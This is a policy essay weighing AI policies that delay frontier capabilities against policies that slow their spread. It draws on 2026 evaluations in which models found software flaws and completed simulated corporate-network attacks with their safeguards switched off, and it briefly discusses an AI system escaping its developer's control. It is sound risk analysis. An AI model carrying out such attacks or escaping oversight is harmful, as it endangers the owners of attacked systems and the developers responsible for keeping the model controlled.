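# Slowing the AI Frontier or Slowing AI's Spread: Which Target Matters More for Catastrophic Risk

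## The two targets and the policies that serve them

An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on specialised chips. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power, or "compute", that only a few companies can do it, and a dangerous new ability usually appears at one of them first. Some policies aim to delay that first appearance. Others aim to slow the ability's spread to more people, companies and states, or to limit how much any of them can use it. During 2026, the ability to find and exploit serious software flaws without expert help went most of the way from being held by a single developer to being generally available.

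### From one developer to anyone with the hardware

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it overnight to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit, a program that uses such a flaw to take control of the machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also compares the model with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, which had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a policy could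 hardly have delayed this ability without also delaying general progress.

The *first-arrival date* is the date when any developer first has a capability. Outsiders often learn it only afterwards. Here it falls some weeks before the announcement, since Anthropic's staff had been testing the model for about a month. Anthropic then held the model back from general sale and gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software first. By late May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and checking and patching them had become the slow part of the work.

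OpenAI released a rival model, GPT-5.5, the same month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that an updated Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The network has no active defenders and the attacker starts inside it, so the test is much easier than attacking a well-guarded company.

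By July the public could use models of this strength, with restrictions. Four publicly released models had by then completed the same attack, according to UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). All four were *hosted models*, which users reach over the internet while the developer keeps the parameters. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban customers. The testers had switched such safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

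An *open-weight model* gives its developer none of these options, because anyone can download its parameters, run them privately and strip out the safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July, with the weights due to follow within days. It completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, which the leading models achieved 20 times on average. Three months later Moonshot announced a stronger version and promised, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, to release the full weights by 4 November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this version matches, on three new simulated networks, a model that Anthropic had released in June. It reached that level even though Moonshot had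 cut hacking material from the model before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The *diffusion lag* is the time from the first-arrival date until a given class of actor can use an adequate equivalent. It depends on both the actor and what counts as adequate. For OpenAI the lag was weeks. For someone who needed a free copy that no company could monitor, one success in ten against a weakly defended network was within reach in the summer, but something close to the June frontier was not available until November. Published averages therefore need careful reading. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but warned that the figure did not predict how soon open models would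 repeat the jump of that April.

Followers can close the gap through their own research, through theft, or through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If the accusation is true, others can copy some of a hosted model's ability even while its weights stay secret.

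A model that is free to download can still be hard to run at scale. The stronger Kimi model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. What an actor can do with a model therefore also depends on *deployment capacity*, the amount of AI work the actor can run at once. This capacity depends mainly on the actor's chips, power and software.

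The number of attempts matters a great deal in hacking, because finding flaws is a search. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A group that can pay for ten thousand runs therefore has a much better chance of finding a flaw than one that can pay for only ten runs of the same model. Prices also affect those chances. At the advertised rates that AISI used in July, a thousand dollars bought about a dozen long attempts at the simulated attack with Opus 4.6, or more than 800 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less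 far in each attempt.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. By then the *frontier*, meaning the most capable systems that exist at a given time, released or not, was well past the ability that had caused alarm in April.

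### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A policy aimed at "the most dangerous models" could apply to whichever models lead the field at the time, or permanently to every model above the April 2026 level. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave these two kinds of target separate names in her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A *frontier target* is defined by the leading systems of the day. For example, a government might want to know what the next one can do, or to delay it. A *fixed-capability target* is defined by one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

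Toner was responding to a familiar argument, and she accepts its premises. She agrees that AI is getting better at coding and science, and that this will at some point make enormously harmful attacks much easier. She also agrees that enough people want to commit such attacks that some will try, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could be a catastrophe. But she rejects the usual conclusion that the only remedy is to keep the capable models out of wide circulation indefinitely.

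Her reason is that the cost of training the best model rises each year, while the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls. The rising cost keeps the companies at the frontier few, large and visible. Meanwhile, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. The same problem applies to bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, since an attacker needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one.

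Toner proposes that society use the *adaptation buffer*, the time between learning that a capability is coming and its wide availability, to prepare defences. Defenders of open-weight models sometimes conclude that controls are pointless and leave it there, but she does not stop there, because the attacks would still be coming. Her examples, many of which need no AI, are help for the operators of power and water systems, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. She cautions that she is not a specialist in either field.

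The buffer and the diffusion lag are easily confused. With the lag measured to the point of wide availability, they are related like this:

*adaptation buffer = warning before first arrival + diffusion lag*

The warning term can be negative. If a developer keeps a new ability secret for two months, defenders lose two months of the lag. Defenders gain time if tests of weaker models show early that an ability is near. Toner argued in 2025 that this had already happened with models' ability to help novices make known pathogens. A six-month delay at the frontier adds six months to the buffer if defenders already know what is coming and the lag stays the same. If they learn of the ability only when it arrives, the buffer starts six months later but is no longer than before.

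Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer, better forecasting and limited delays in releasing models openly, so she does not oppose slowing spread as such. She says her argument does not cover the risk that AI systems escape human control, where she doubts that adapting as problems arise would work. She also says it does not apply to frontier targets. Chip export controls, for example, cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they might reduce the number of players able to assemble the hundreds of thousands needed for frontier training. Toner concedes that very fast progress could make every buffer too short to use.

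### A plan for denying AI to rogue actors

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month earlier, in March 2025, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who were respectively the director of the Center for AI Safety, a former chief executive of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats rival states and rogue actors (terrorists and small pariah states) as separate problems. It argues that deterrence can restrain states' intentions because states respond to threats. Terrorists are less predictable, so others have to restrict what they can do.

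The plan for rogue actors has three parts. *Compute security* treats advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check the chips' locations against records, and the chips could report their own location and shut down if moved across a forbidden border. *Information security* protects model weights from theft and staff leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want it strong enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group, but think that stopping a superpower's spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. For hosted models, *AI security* means training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking users' identities in a way that still lets legitimate virologists work.

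"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts a different mechanism between major powers, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival close to AI-based dominance, or about to lose control of its system, would sabotage the project, first covertly and in the extreme by striking data centres. According to the paper, fear of sabotage could postpone superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The paper therefore contains both a frontier target, enforced by threats between states, and a set of fixed-capability targets aimed at everyone else.

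Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and say that it buys time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This is close to Toner's own position, although Toner reads them as wanting to deny access indefinitely. The two sides still disagree about chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation above 95 percent between the compute used to make a model and its benchmark scores, and infer that denying chips denies ability. The correlation supports controls on anyone who wants the best model now, but it doesn't establish how much compute today's level of ability will need in three years, which Toner's objection depends on.

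### What each instrument acts on first

The table sorts the main instruments by the quantity that each one changes most directly. An instrument may go on to change the others.

| Instrument | What it restricts | Acts first on | Possible further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Size or timing of the largest training runs | First-arrival date | Shorter diffusion lag, if followers keep working while the leader waits |
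| Chip export controls | Sales of advanced chips to certain countries or buyers | Deployment capacity | Longer diffusion lag for buyers who can no longer train a comparable model |
| Rules on rented compute | Who may hire chips in another firm's data centre | Deployment capacity | Longer diffusion lag for developers who train on hired chips |
| Limits on hosted models | Who may use a model online, and for what | Diffusion lag | Fewer outputs available for distillation |
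| Limits on open weights | Publication of a model's parameters | Diffusion lag | Lower deployment capacity for actors who would run private copies |
| Security of model weights | Theft by outsiders and leaks by staff | Diffusion lag | Later first-arrival date, if strict security slows research |

Only limits on training and sabotage of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe would act primarily on the first-arrival date. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a limit on a hosted model. The ability already existed, and the company changed only who could use it and when. Export controls are the hardest to classify because their effect depends on the buyer. They reduce an established foreign developer's capacity but may not affect a small group that needs only a few chips. If the buyer would otherwise have led the field, they could even delay the first-arrival date.

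### Three routes to catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues name rogue actors, uncontrolled AI systems and rival states as three threats to national security. Each corresponds to a route by which AI could lead to catastrophe, and the better target may differ by route.

- **Misuse by many actors.** An attacker needs only a model that is good enough, so the danger depends on when a fixed level of ability reaches people who would use it to kill, and on what defences exist by then.
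- **Loss of control of an AI system.** The first developer to build a sufficiently capable system could lose control of it before anyone else has a copy, particularly through *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more capable AI, yet wider spread would also increase the number of developers who could make the same mistake.
- **Conflict or domination between states.** What counts here is each state's position relative to its rivals, including how many chips it has to run its models on, so a policy that holds one state back may prevent an arms race, hand the other side a decisive lead, or provoke an attack.

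## How a capability spreads as costs fall

Toner's case against permanent controls rests on the falling cost of reproducing any given AI ability. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives this example and builds a simple model of how falling costs spread AI abilities. The paper appeared in 2025 at AAAI, a large annual AI conference.

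### The access effect and the performance effect

Training gets cheaper because newer chips perform more operations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. Pilz and colleagues combine these gains into "compute efficiency", the rate at which money spent on training turns into performance. If H converts dollars into operations and A converts operations into performance, then spending i dollars gives

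*performance = A(H(i))*

and both A and H improve over time. On a graph of performance against spending, the whole curve moves. Read across the graph, at a fixed level of performance, the move is an *access effect*: the same model costs less, so more actors can afford to train it. Read upwards, at a fixed level of spending, it is a *performance effect*: the same money buys a better model.

Because of the performance effect, the spread of a capability does not by itself erase a lead. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach a dangerous capability, X. By the time the smaller company can do the same, the large investor has reached a more dangerous capability, Y. The individual gets X later still. New dangers therefore tend to appear first at the few companies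 that spend most, and then to spread even if those companies never share anything. There are exceptions, because some specialised systems need far less computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues think that specialised biological tools of this kind could help someone design a weapon.

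As Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, the example wrongly assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. Leaders' budgets are growing fast. The cost of training frontier models has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Leaders also share less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Growing budgets and greater secrecy both widen the lead. But followers who can download or steal a finished model may not need a training budget at all.

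Pilz and colleagues are hopeful about defence, with a large exception for fields that favour the attacker. A leader with a better model can use it to find software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models, as Anthropic and its partners attempted in the spring of 2026. Even a leader whose model is barely better can run many more copies of it. But an excellent protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse one. For such "offence-dominant" capabilities, they recommend that governments act early by restricting other things attackers need, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA, and if necessary by preparing moratoria on particular lines of research. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary for a general audience, adds that governments may sometimes do well to "buy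 time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

### The case that small models catch up

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, so their model does not show how much a leader gains by spending more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gain will eventually be very small. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year. The rival starts with the same $1,000 and multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective.

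Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by *loss*, which records how badly a model predicts text, so that lower is better. Loss falls with effective compute C roughly as

*loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

where 1.7 is the part that no amount of compute removes. The small exponent means that each further reduction takes a much larger multiple of compute. With the paper's figures, the gap between the two developers widens for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then shrinks. After ten years the rich developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek one, and the gap is down to about 0.09. After twenty years it is about 0.01.

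Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which the leaders are far ahead a "governance window", when rules can focus on a few large organisations. After it closes, they argue, limits on total compute will not keep frontier abilities from becoming ubiquitous. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate, as current frontier models increasingly do. They also acknowledge that a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in what models can do, especially in a contest with an opponent. Their evidence from real models was mixed, with the gap closing among models sold at a fixed low price but seemingly constant or growing among models of a fixed size.

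The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pilz and colleagues had already allowed for diminishing returns and for performance ceilings that let followers catch up. Both papers also imply that any fixed level of capability eventually reaches actors with small budgets. The papers differ on whether the leader will still have a usefully better model by then. This difference matters little if an older model is good enough for an attack, but it matters a great deal to a defender who relies on having the better model.

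In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) showed that the answer depends on what one measures. They proved that on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, a developer with a constant budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially. If the score has no upper limit, the gap closes only when the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

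One ability can have scores of both kinds. Fogelson and colleagues used the trend in *time horizons*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The gap between the frontier and a developer with a constant budget keeps growing when measured by time horizon, but it opens and then closes when measured by the chance of completing a one-hour task, because no model can score above 100 percent. Similarly, the strongest chess programs keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength makes no difference against human opponents.

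Which view is right for a given danger therefore depends on how harm grows with ability. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, small developers will eventually build such models, and better ones will add little. If harm depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or on outwitting defenders who use newer models, the leader's advantage can last. Hacking probably belongs partly in each group, since any adequate model can break into an unattended old system but may not get into a well-defended one. Convergence also requires that some progress in chips and algorithms reach everyone. Secrecy at the leading companies would slow it, though Fogelson and colleagues point out that only a complete halt to shared progress would prevent it.

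### How long a follower has to wait

A short formula turns falling costs into a waiting time. Suppose that training a model with some capability costs C dollars when the capability first appears, and that this cost falls by a factor g each year. After t years it is C/g^t. An actor with a constant budget b can afford it once the cost has fallen to b, which happens after

*t = ln(C/b) / ln(g)* years.

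If a capability first costs $1 billion, the cost has to fall a hundredfold before an actor with $10 million can afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, that takes 4.2 years when g is 3 and 2 years when g is 10. If the actor's budget also grows by a factor of h each year, the wait is shorter because g × h replaces g.

A control that multiplies the actor's cost by k, for example by forcing it to buy smuggled or inferior chips, adds a delay of ln(k)/ln(g) years. Doubling the cost adds 7.6 months at g = 3 and 3.6 months at g = 10. The delay is the same for rich and poor followers, as long as the control multiplies both their costs by k. It does not accumulate, so a control that permanently doubles costs delays the follower by the same few months on every later capability.

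How fast a capability spreads therefore depends almost entirely on g, and estimates of g vary widely. Hardware accounts for the smaller share. Epoch AI's dashboard shows chip performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. For software, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of roughly two to six times a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), offers a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but says this guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its forecast for the following year was 20 times, with an interval from 2 to 200.

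*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is at the low end, with a figure of about 2.5 times a year and a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four estimates and focuses mainly on the cost of running models. Estimates disagree because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long, and the usual statistical methods assume that all developers have equally good software at any given moment.

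Multiplying Ho's figures by the hardware gain gives a total g of about 15, with a range of about 3 to 75. The table applies these values to a capability that first costs $1 billion.

| | g = 3 | g = 15 | g = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait with a budget of $100 million | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| Wait with a budget of $10 million | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Wait with a budget of $1,000 | 12.6 years | 5.1 years | 3.2 years |
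| Extra delay if a control doubles the cost | 7.6 months | 3.1 months | 1.9 months |
| Extra delay if a control multiplies the cost by ten | 25 months | 10 months | 6 months |

The estimated waits for the smallest budgets are probably too short, because efficiency gains seem to favour those who already have a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on small language models trained with and without the main advances of the past decade. Earlier research had found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5. Much of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over its predecessor grows with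 compute. However, the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. They also don't fully capture improvements in training data, which Ho thinks may be the larger source of progress.

Distillation also complicates the estimates, because a follower that trains on a leader's outputs needs far less compute, and the usual accounting counts only the follower's share. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a copy that kept 97 percent of an older model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Some of the measured fall in cost may depend on a leader having already built the better model and let others query it. Discussing the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI observed that distillation mostly produces an access effect, bringing followers closer without advancing the frontier.

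Governments could also try to reduce g. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that any lasting limit on the size of training runs would need restrictions on research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient, because governments would otherwise have to keep lowering the limit until it covered small private clusters. Cutting g from 10 to 3 would roughly double every waiting time in the formula, which supports this reasoning. The research restrictions would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking and interviewing researchers, but expects this to fail if AI systems start doing the research.

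### When the follower does not have to train anything

Anyone who obtains a published or stolen model avoids paying to train it and needs only enough hardware to run it. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train can run on a cluster of a few. In these cases, the diffusion lag is the time it takes somebody to publish or steal the weights.

In the table above, someone with $1,000 waits about five years at the central value of g. Yet Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The owners of those cards didn't have to train the models, because companies with far larger budgets had paid for the training and then given the results away. For small actors, decisions about publishing and securing models can therefore matter much more than anything that raises the cost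 of training.

The cost of using a model also falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten per year between 2024 and 2025. It attributes a factor of about three per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Someone who obtains a model but can afford to run only a few copies will be able to run many more a year later, either of that model or of a cheaper equivalent.

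### How long defenders are exposed

A longer lag is useful for defence only if somebody uses the time. The following arithmetic is a simple illustration, with invented numbers. Defenders start work at date s and need a time R to finish. The capability first arrives at date T, and attackers get it after a further lag L. The period in which attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready is

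*exposure = max(0, s + R − T − L)*

which is the time the defence takes minus the adaptation buffer, or zero if the buffer is long enough. Let R be 24 months, and count the other dates in months from the original date of first arrival.

| Case | s | T | L | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 months |
| First arrival 12 months later; defenders wait for the first demonstration | 12 | 12 | 6 | 18 months |
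| First arrival 12 months later; defenders start on the original date | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| Lag 6 months longer | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 months |

Delaying a capability's first arrival helps only defenders who prepare without waiting for proof that it exists. Adding six months to the lag before followers acquire it removes six months of exposure even for defenders who wait, because the capability still first appears, and still alarms people, on the original date. To add those six months purely by raising followers' training costs, a control would have to multiply the costs by the square root of g, the factor by which they fall each year. That is about 1.7 times if g is 3, but nearly 4 times if g is 15.

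The rows with a later first arrival assume that the lag stays at six months, which favors the policy. In the cost formula, the follower's date depends on its own budget and the general fall in costs, not on when the leader trains. If only the leader pauses for six months, attackers still get the capability in month 6, the same month as the leader, and the lag falls to zero. Exposure remains 18 months if defenders started on the original date, and rises to 24 if they waited for a demonstration, which now comes six months later. The pause would also slow attackers if they depend on distilling the leader's model, copying its published methods or stealing its weights, or if it slowed efficiency research everywhere.

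In practice, defence improves gradually, and R may shrink if defenders can use the new model before attackers can. But more capable AI does not shorten every part of the work. In the spring of 2026, AI found flaws faster than people could check and patch them. An offence-dominant capability may have no adequate defence. R is then infinite, and a later arrival or a longer lag only postpones the danger.

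The lag drops out altogether if the harm happens inside the first developer. Suppose that a company's new system escapes its control, and that researchers need 24 months to work out how to contain such a system. The danger begins at T, when the system exists:

*exposure = max(0, s + R − T)*

If the research starts when the system arrives, exposure lasts 24 months, whether rivals are six months or six years behind. Delaying the system by a year cuts exposure to 12 months if researchers still start on the original date, but leaves it at 24 if they must study the system to make progress. In this scenario, only delaying the first system, starting the research earlier or speeding it up can reduce exposure.

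The lag between developers matters again once a second developer can build the same model. Pilz and colleagues consider a leader that correctly judges its model to be uncontrollable and never deploys it. As costs keep falling, more developers can build the same model, and each has to make the same judgement. They conclude that a joint pause by developers is likely to work only while few actors have such capabilities, and that a longer pause might require worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute.

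## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Withholding a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers, and the two groups may not wait equally long for a replacement. An intelligence agency can try to steal the weights, and a criminal group can buy access through an intermediary or switch to a foreign model. A small water utility, or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, often has no comparable option. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. Its analysis begins after a laboratory has trained a dangerous model, so it covers misuse and the diffusion lag, but not loss of control inside the laboratory or ways to delay the first dangerous model.

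### Three populations and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use the model into three populations. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as states and organised crime, go looking for a substitute when a laboratory shuts them out. *Opportunistic adversaries* mostly don't, and become a threat only when a capable model is free and easy to use. *Distributed defenders* are the many maintainers and organisations that each protect their own systems. The laboratory chooses among four policies:

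- **Control.** The model stays behind a hosted or gated service.
- **Defender-first window.** Selected defenders get the model at once, and the laboratory publishes the weights after a set time.
- **Safeguarded open weights.** The laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The laboratory publishes immediately and leaves most of the safeguards off.

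Commey assumes that when a model is withheld, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Each group has its own constant rate, λ, so a group that has already waited a year is no more likely to succeed in the next month than it was in the first. The average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

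A laboratory acting in the public interest would choose the policy with the highest welfare:

*welfare = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [benefit − harm(t)] dt − irreversible loss*

The discount rate ρ is 0.35 a year, so a harm one year away counts about 70 percent as much as the same harm today. Benefit includes privacy, competition and freedom from a single supplier. Harm has a constant part for opportunistic misuse and a part that grows at an increasing rate as adversaries' abilities pull ahead of defenders'. The last term is a one-time penalty, mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

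### Who gains from a release

Commey's first proposition compares how long each population has the capability under control. A group that finds a substitute at time T has it from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ in discounted years. Averaging over all the possible values of T gives

*discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))*

This rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey calls this *access inversion*. At the baseline rates, adversaries have the capability for 73 percent of all discounted time and defenders for 67 percent, a difference of about two months.

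The second proposition asks what a release would add by some chosen date. After h years of restriction, a population still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−λh). If the model is worth q to that population, immediate release adds

*expected gain = q × e^(−λh)*

because release makes no difference to anyone who would have had a substitute by then anyway. The table uses the baseline rates, a horizon of one year and a value of 1 for everybody.

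| Population | Chance of having a substitute within a year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | close to 0 | nearly 1 |

Release therefore adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, but it adds most for opportunists. Defenders' lead over sophisticated adversaries is fragile. Elsewhere in the baseline, Commey assumes that the model is worth slightly more to an adversary (1.10) than to a defender (0.95). With those values, defenders gain 0.47 over one year and sophisticated adversaries gain 0.43, but the adversaries gain more over any horizon shorter than about seven months. Officials using the same figures could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they are worried about the next six months or the next two years.

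Restriction can still be useful despite access inversion. In the baseline, it makes sophisticated adversaries wait a year on average, while defenders wait 17 months. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage adversaries do with the model and how much defenders prevent, and the two propositions do not specify either amount.

### When open release overtakes control

To compare the policies by formula, Commey first assumes that harm rises in proportion to each side's capability. Under open release, adversaries have the model from the first day, so their skill at finding substitutes makes no difference. Under control, faster substitution means more harm. As λ rises, then, control gets steadily worse while open release stays where it was, and they may cross. The crossing point is

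*λ\* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)*

Here θ is how much worse open release would be than control if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by all the harm they would do if they had the model from day one. If θ is 0.5, open release is better when adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, that average must be below four months. If θ is 1 or more, control is better even when adversaries find a substitute immediately, because opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss outweigh everything that defenders and other users gain.

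In the limiting case, a state already has an equally good model of its own. Commey points out that withholding a model then takes nothing from that state and may leave domestic defenders worse equipped. This argument holds only if the state's ability is exactly the same whether or not the model is withheld, and it does not address the opportunists.

With the steeper harm function and all the baseline values, the July version of the paper ranks a defender-first window of 1.72 years highest, at −1.067 on an arbitrary scale. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, control −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Safeguards improve the score of open weights even though experts can remove them, because Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse while reducing defenders' effectiveness by 13 percent.

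Much of safeguarded open weights' lead over control comes from the assumed benefits rather than security. Commey assumes a yearly benefit of 0.34 for open weights and 0.08 for control. Over time, that difference adds 0.74 to open weights' advantage on the welfare scale, about twice their overall lead of 0.35. If both policies had the same benefit, control would lead by about 0.40. Doubling the irreversible loss from publishing, from 0.38 to 0.76, would also put control ahead.

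That second sensitivity is more serious for catastrophic risk. Commey states that the model does not derive the social cost of catastrophe, so the analyst has to supply the expected size of an irreversible loss, such as a pandemic that begins with a published AI model. Two analysts who agree about who finds substitutes first can therefore get different results from Commey's model, which will favor control if they think that cost is very large and may favor open weights if they think it is small.

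Commey tested the ranking on 2,048 combinations of eleven inputs, spread evenly across each input's range. In the reference design, adversaries find substitutes at 0.3 to 3 times the defenders' rate. Two more designs use narrower and wider ranges. The table shows how often each policy comes out best.

| Ranges | Control | Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | Minimally restricted open weights |
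|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| Reference | 16% | 76% | 8% |
| Wide | 30% | 53% | 17% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations in a grid, not probabilities. Widening the ranges makes control the best policy nearly five times as often, so figures such as the reference design's 44 percent for safeguarded release mostly reflect the analyst's choice of bounds. Comparisons within the reference design are more informative. Control is the best policy in 26 percent of combinations in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 11 percent in the quarter with the fastest. Its share rises from under 1 percent in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38 percent in the quarter with the most. The paper's title question is about sophisticated adversaries, but in its results the case for control depends more on how many casual attackers a release would create.

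In a later revision, Commey varies thirteen inputs, adding the size of the general benefits and the extra irreversible loss from leaving safeguards off, and concludes that these two affect the ranking as much as the speed of substitution does.

### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window helps only if the chosen defenders get protection into place before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. Suppose that defenders finish at a constant rate μ and the window lasts τ years. The chance that they finish around time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries are still without a substitute is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives Commey's formula:

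*chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

With a deployment rate of 2 a year, an adversary rate of 0.95 and a window of six months, the fraction is 2/2.95, or 0.68, and the bracket is 0.77, so the chance of success is 0.52. The next table shows the chance of success for other deployment rates and window lengths.

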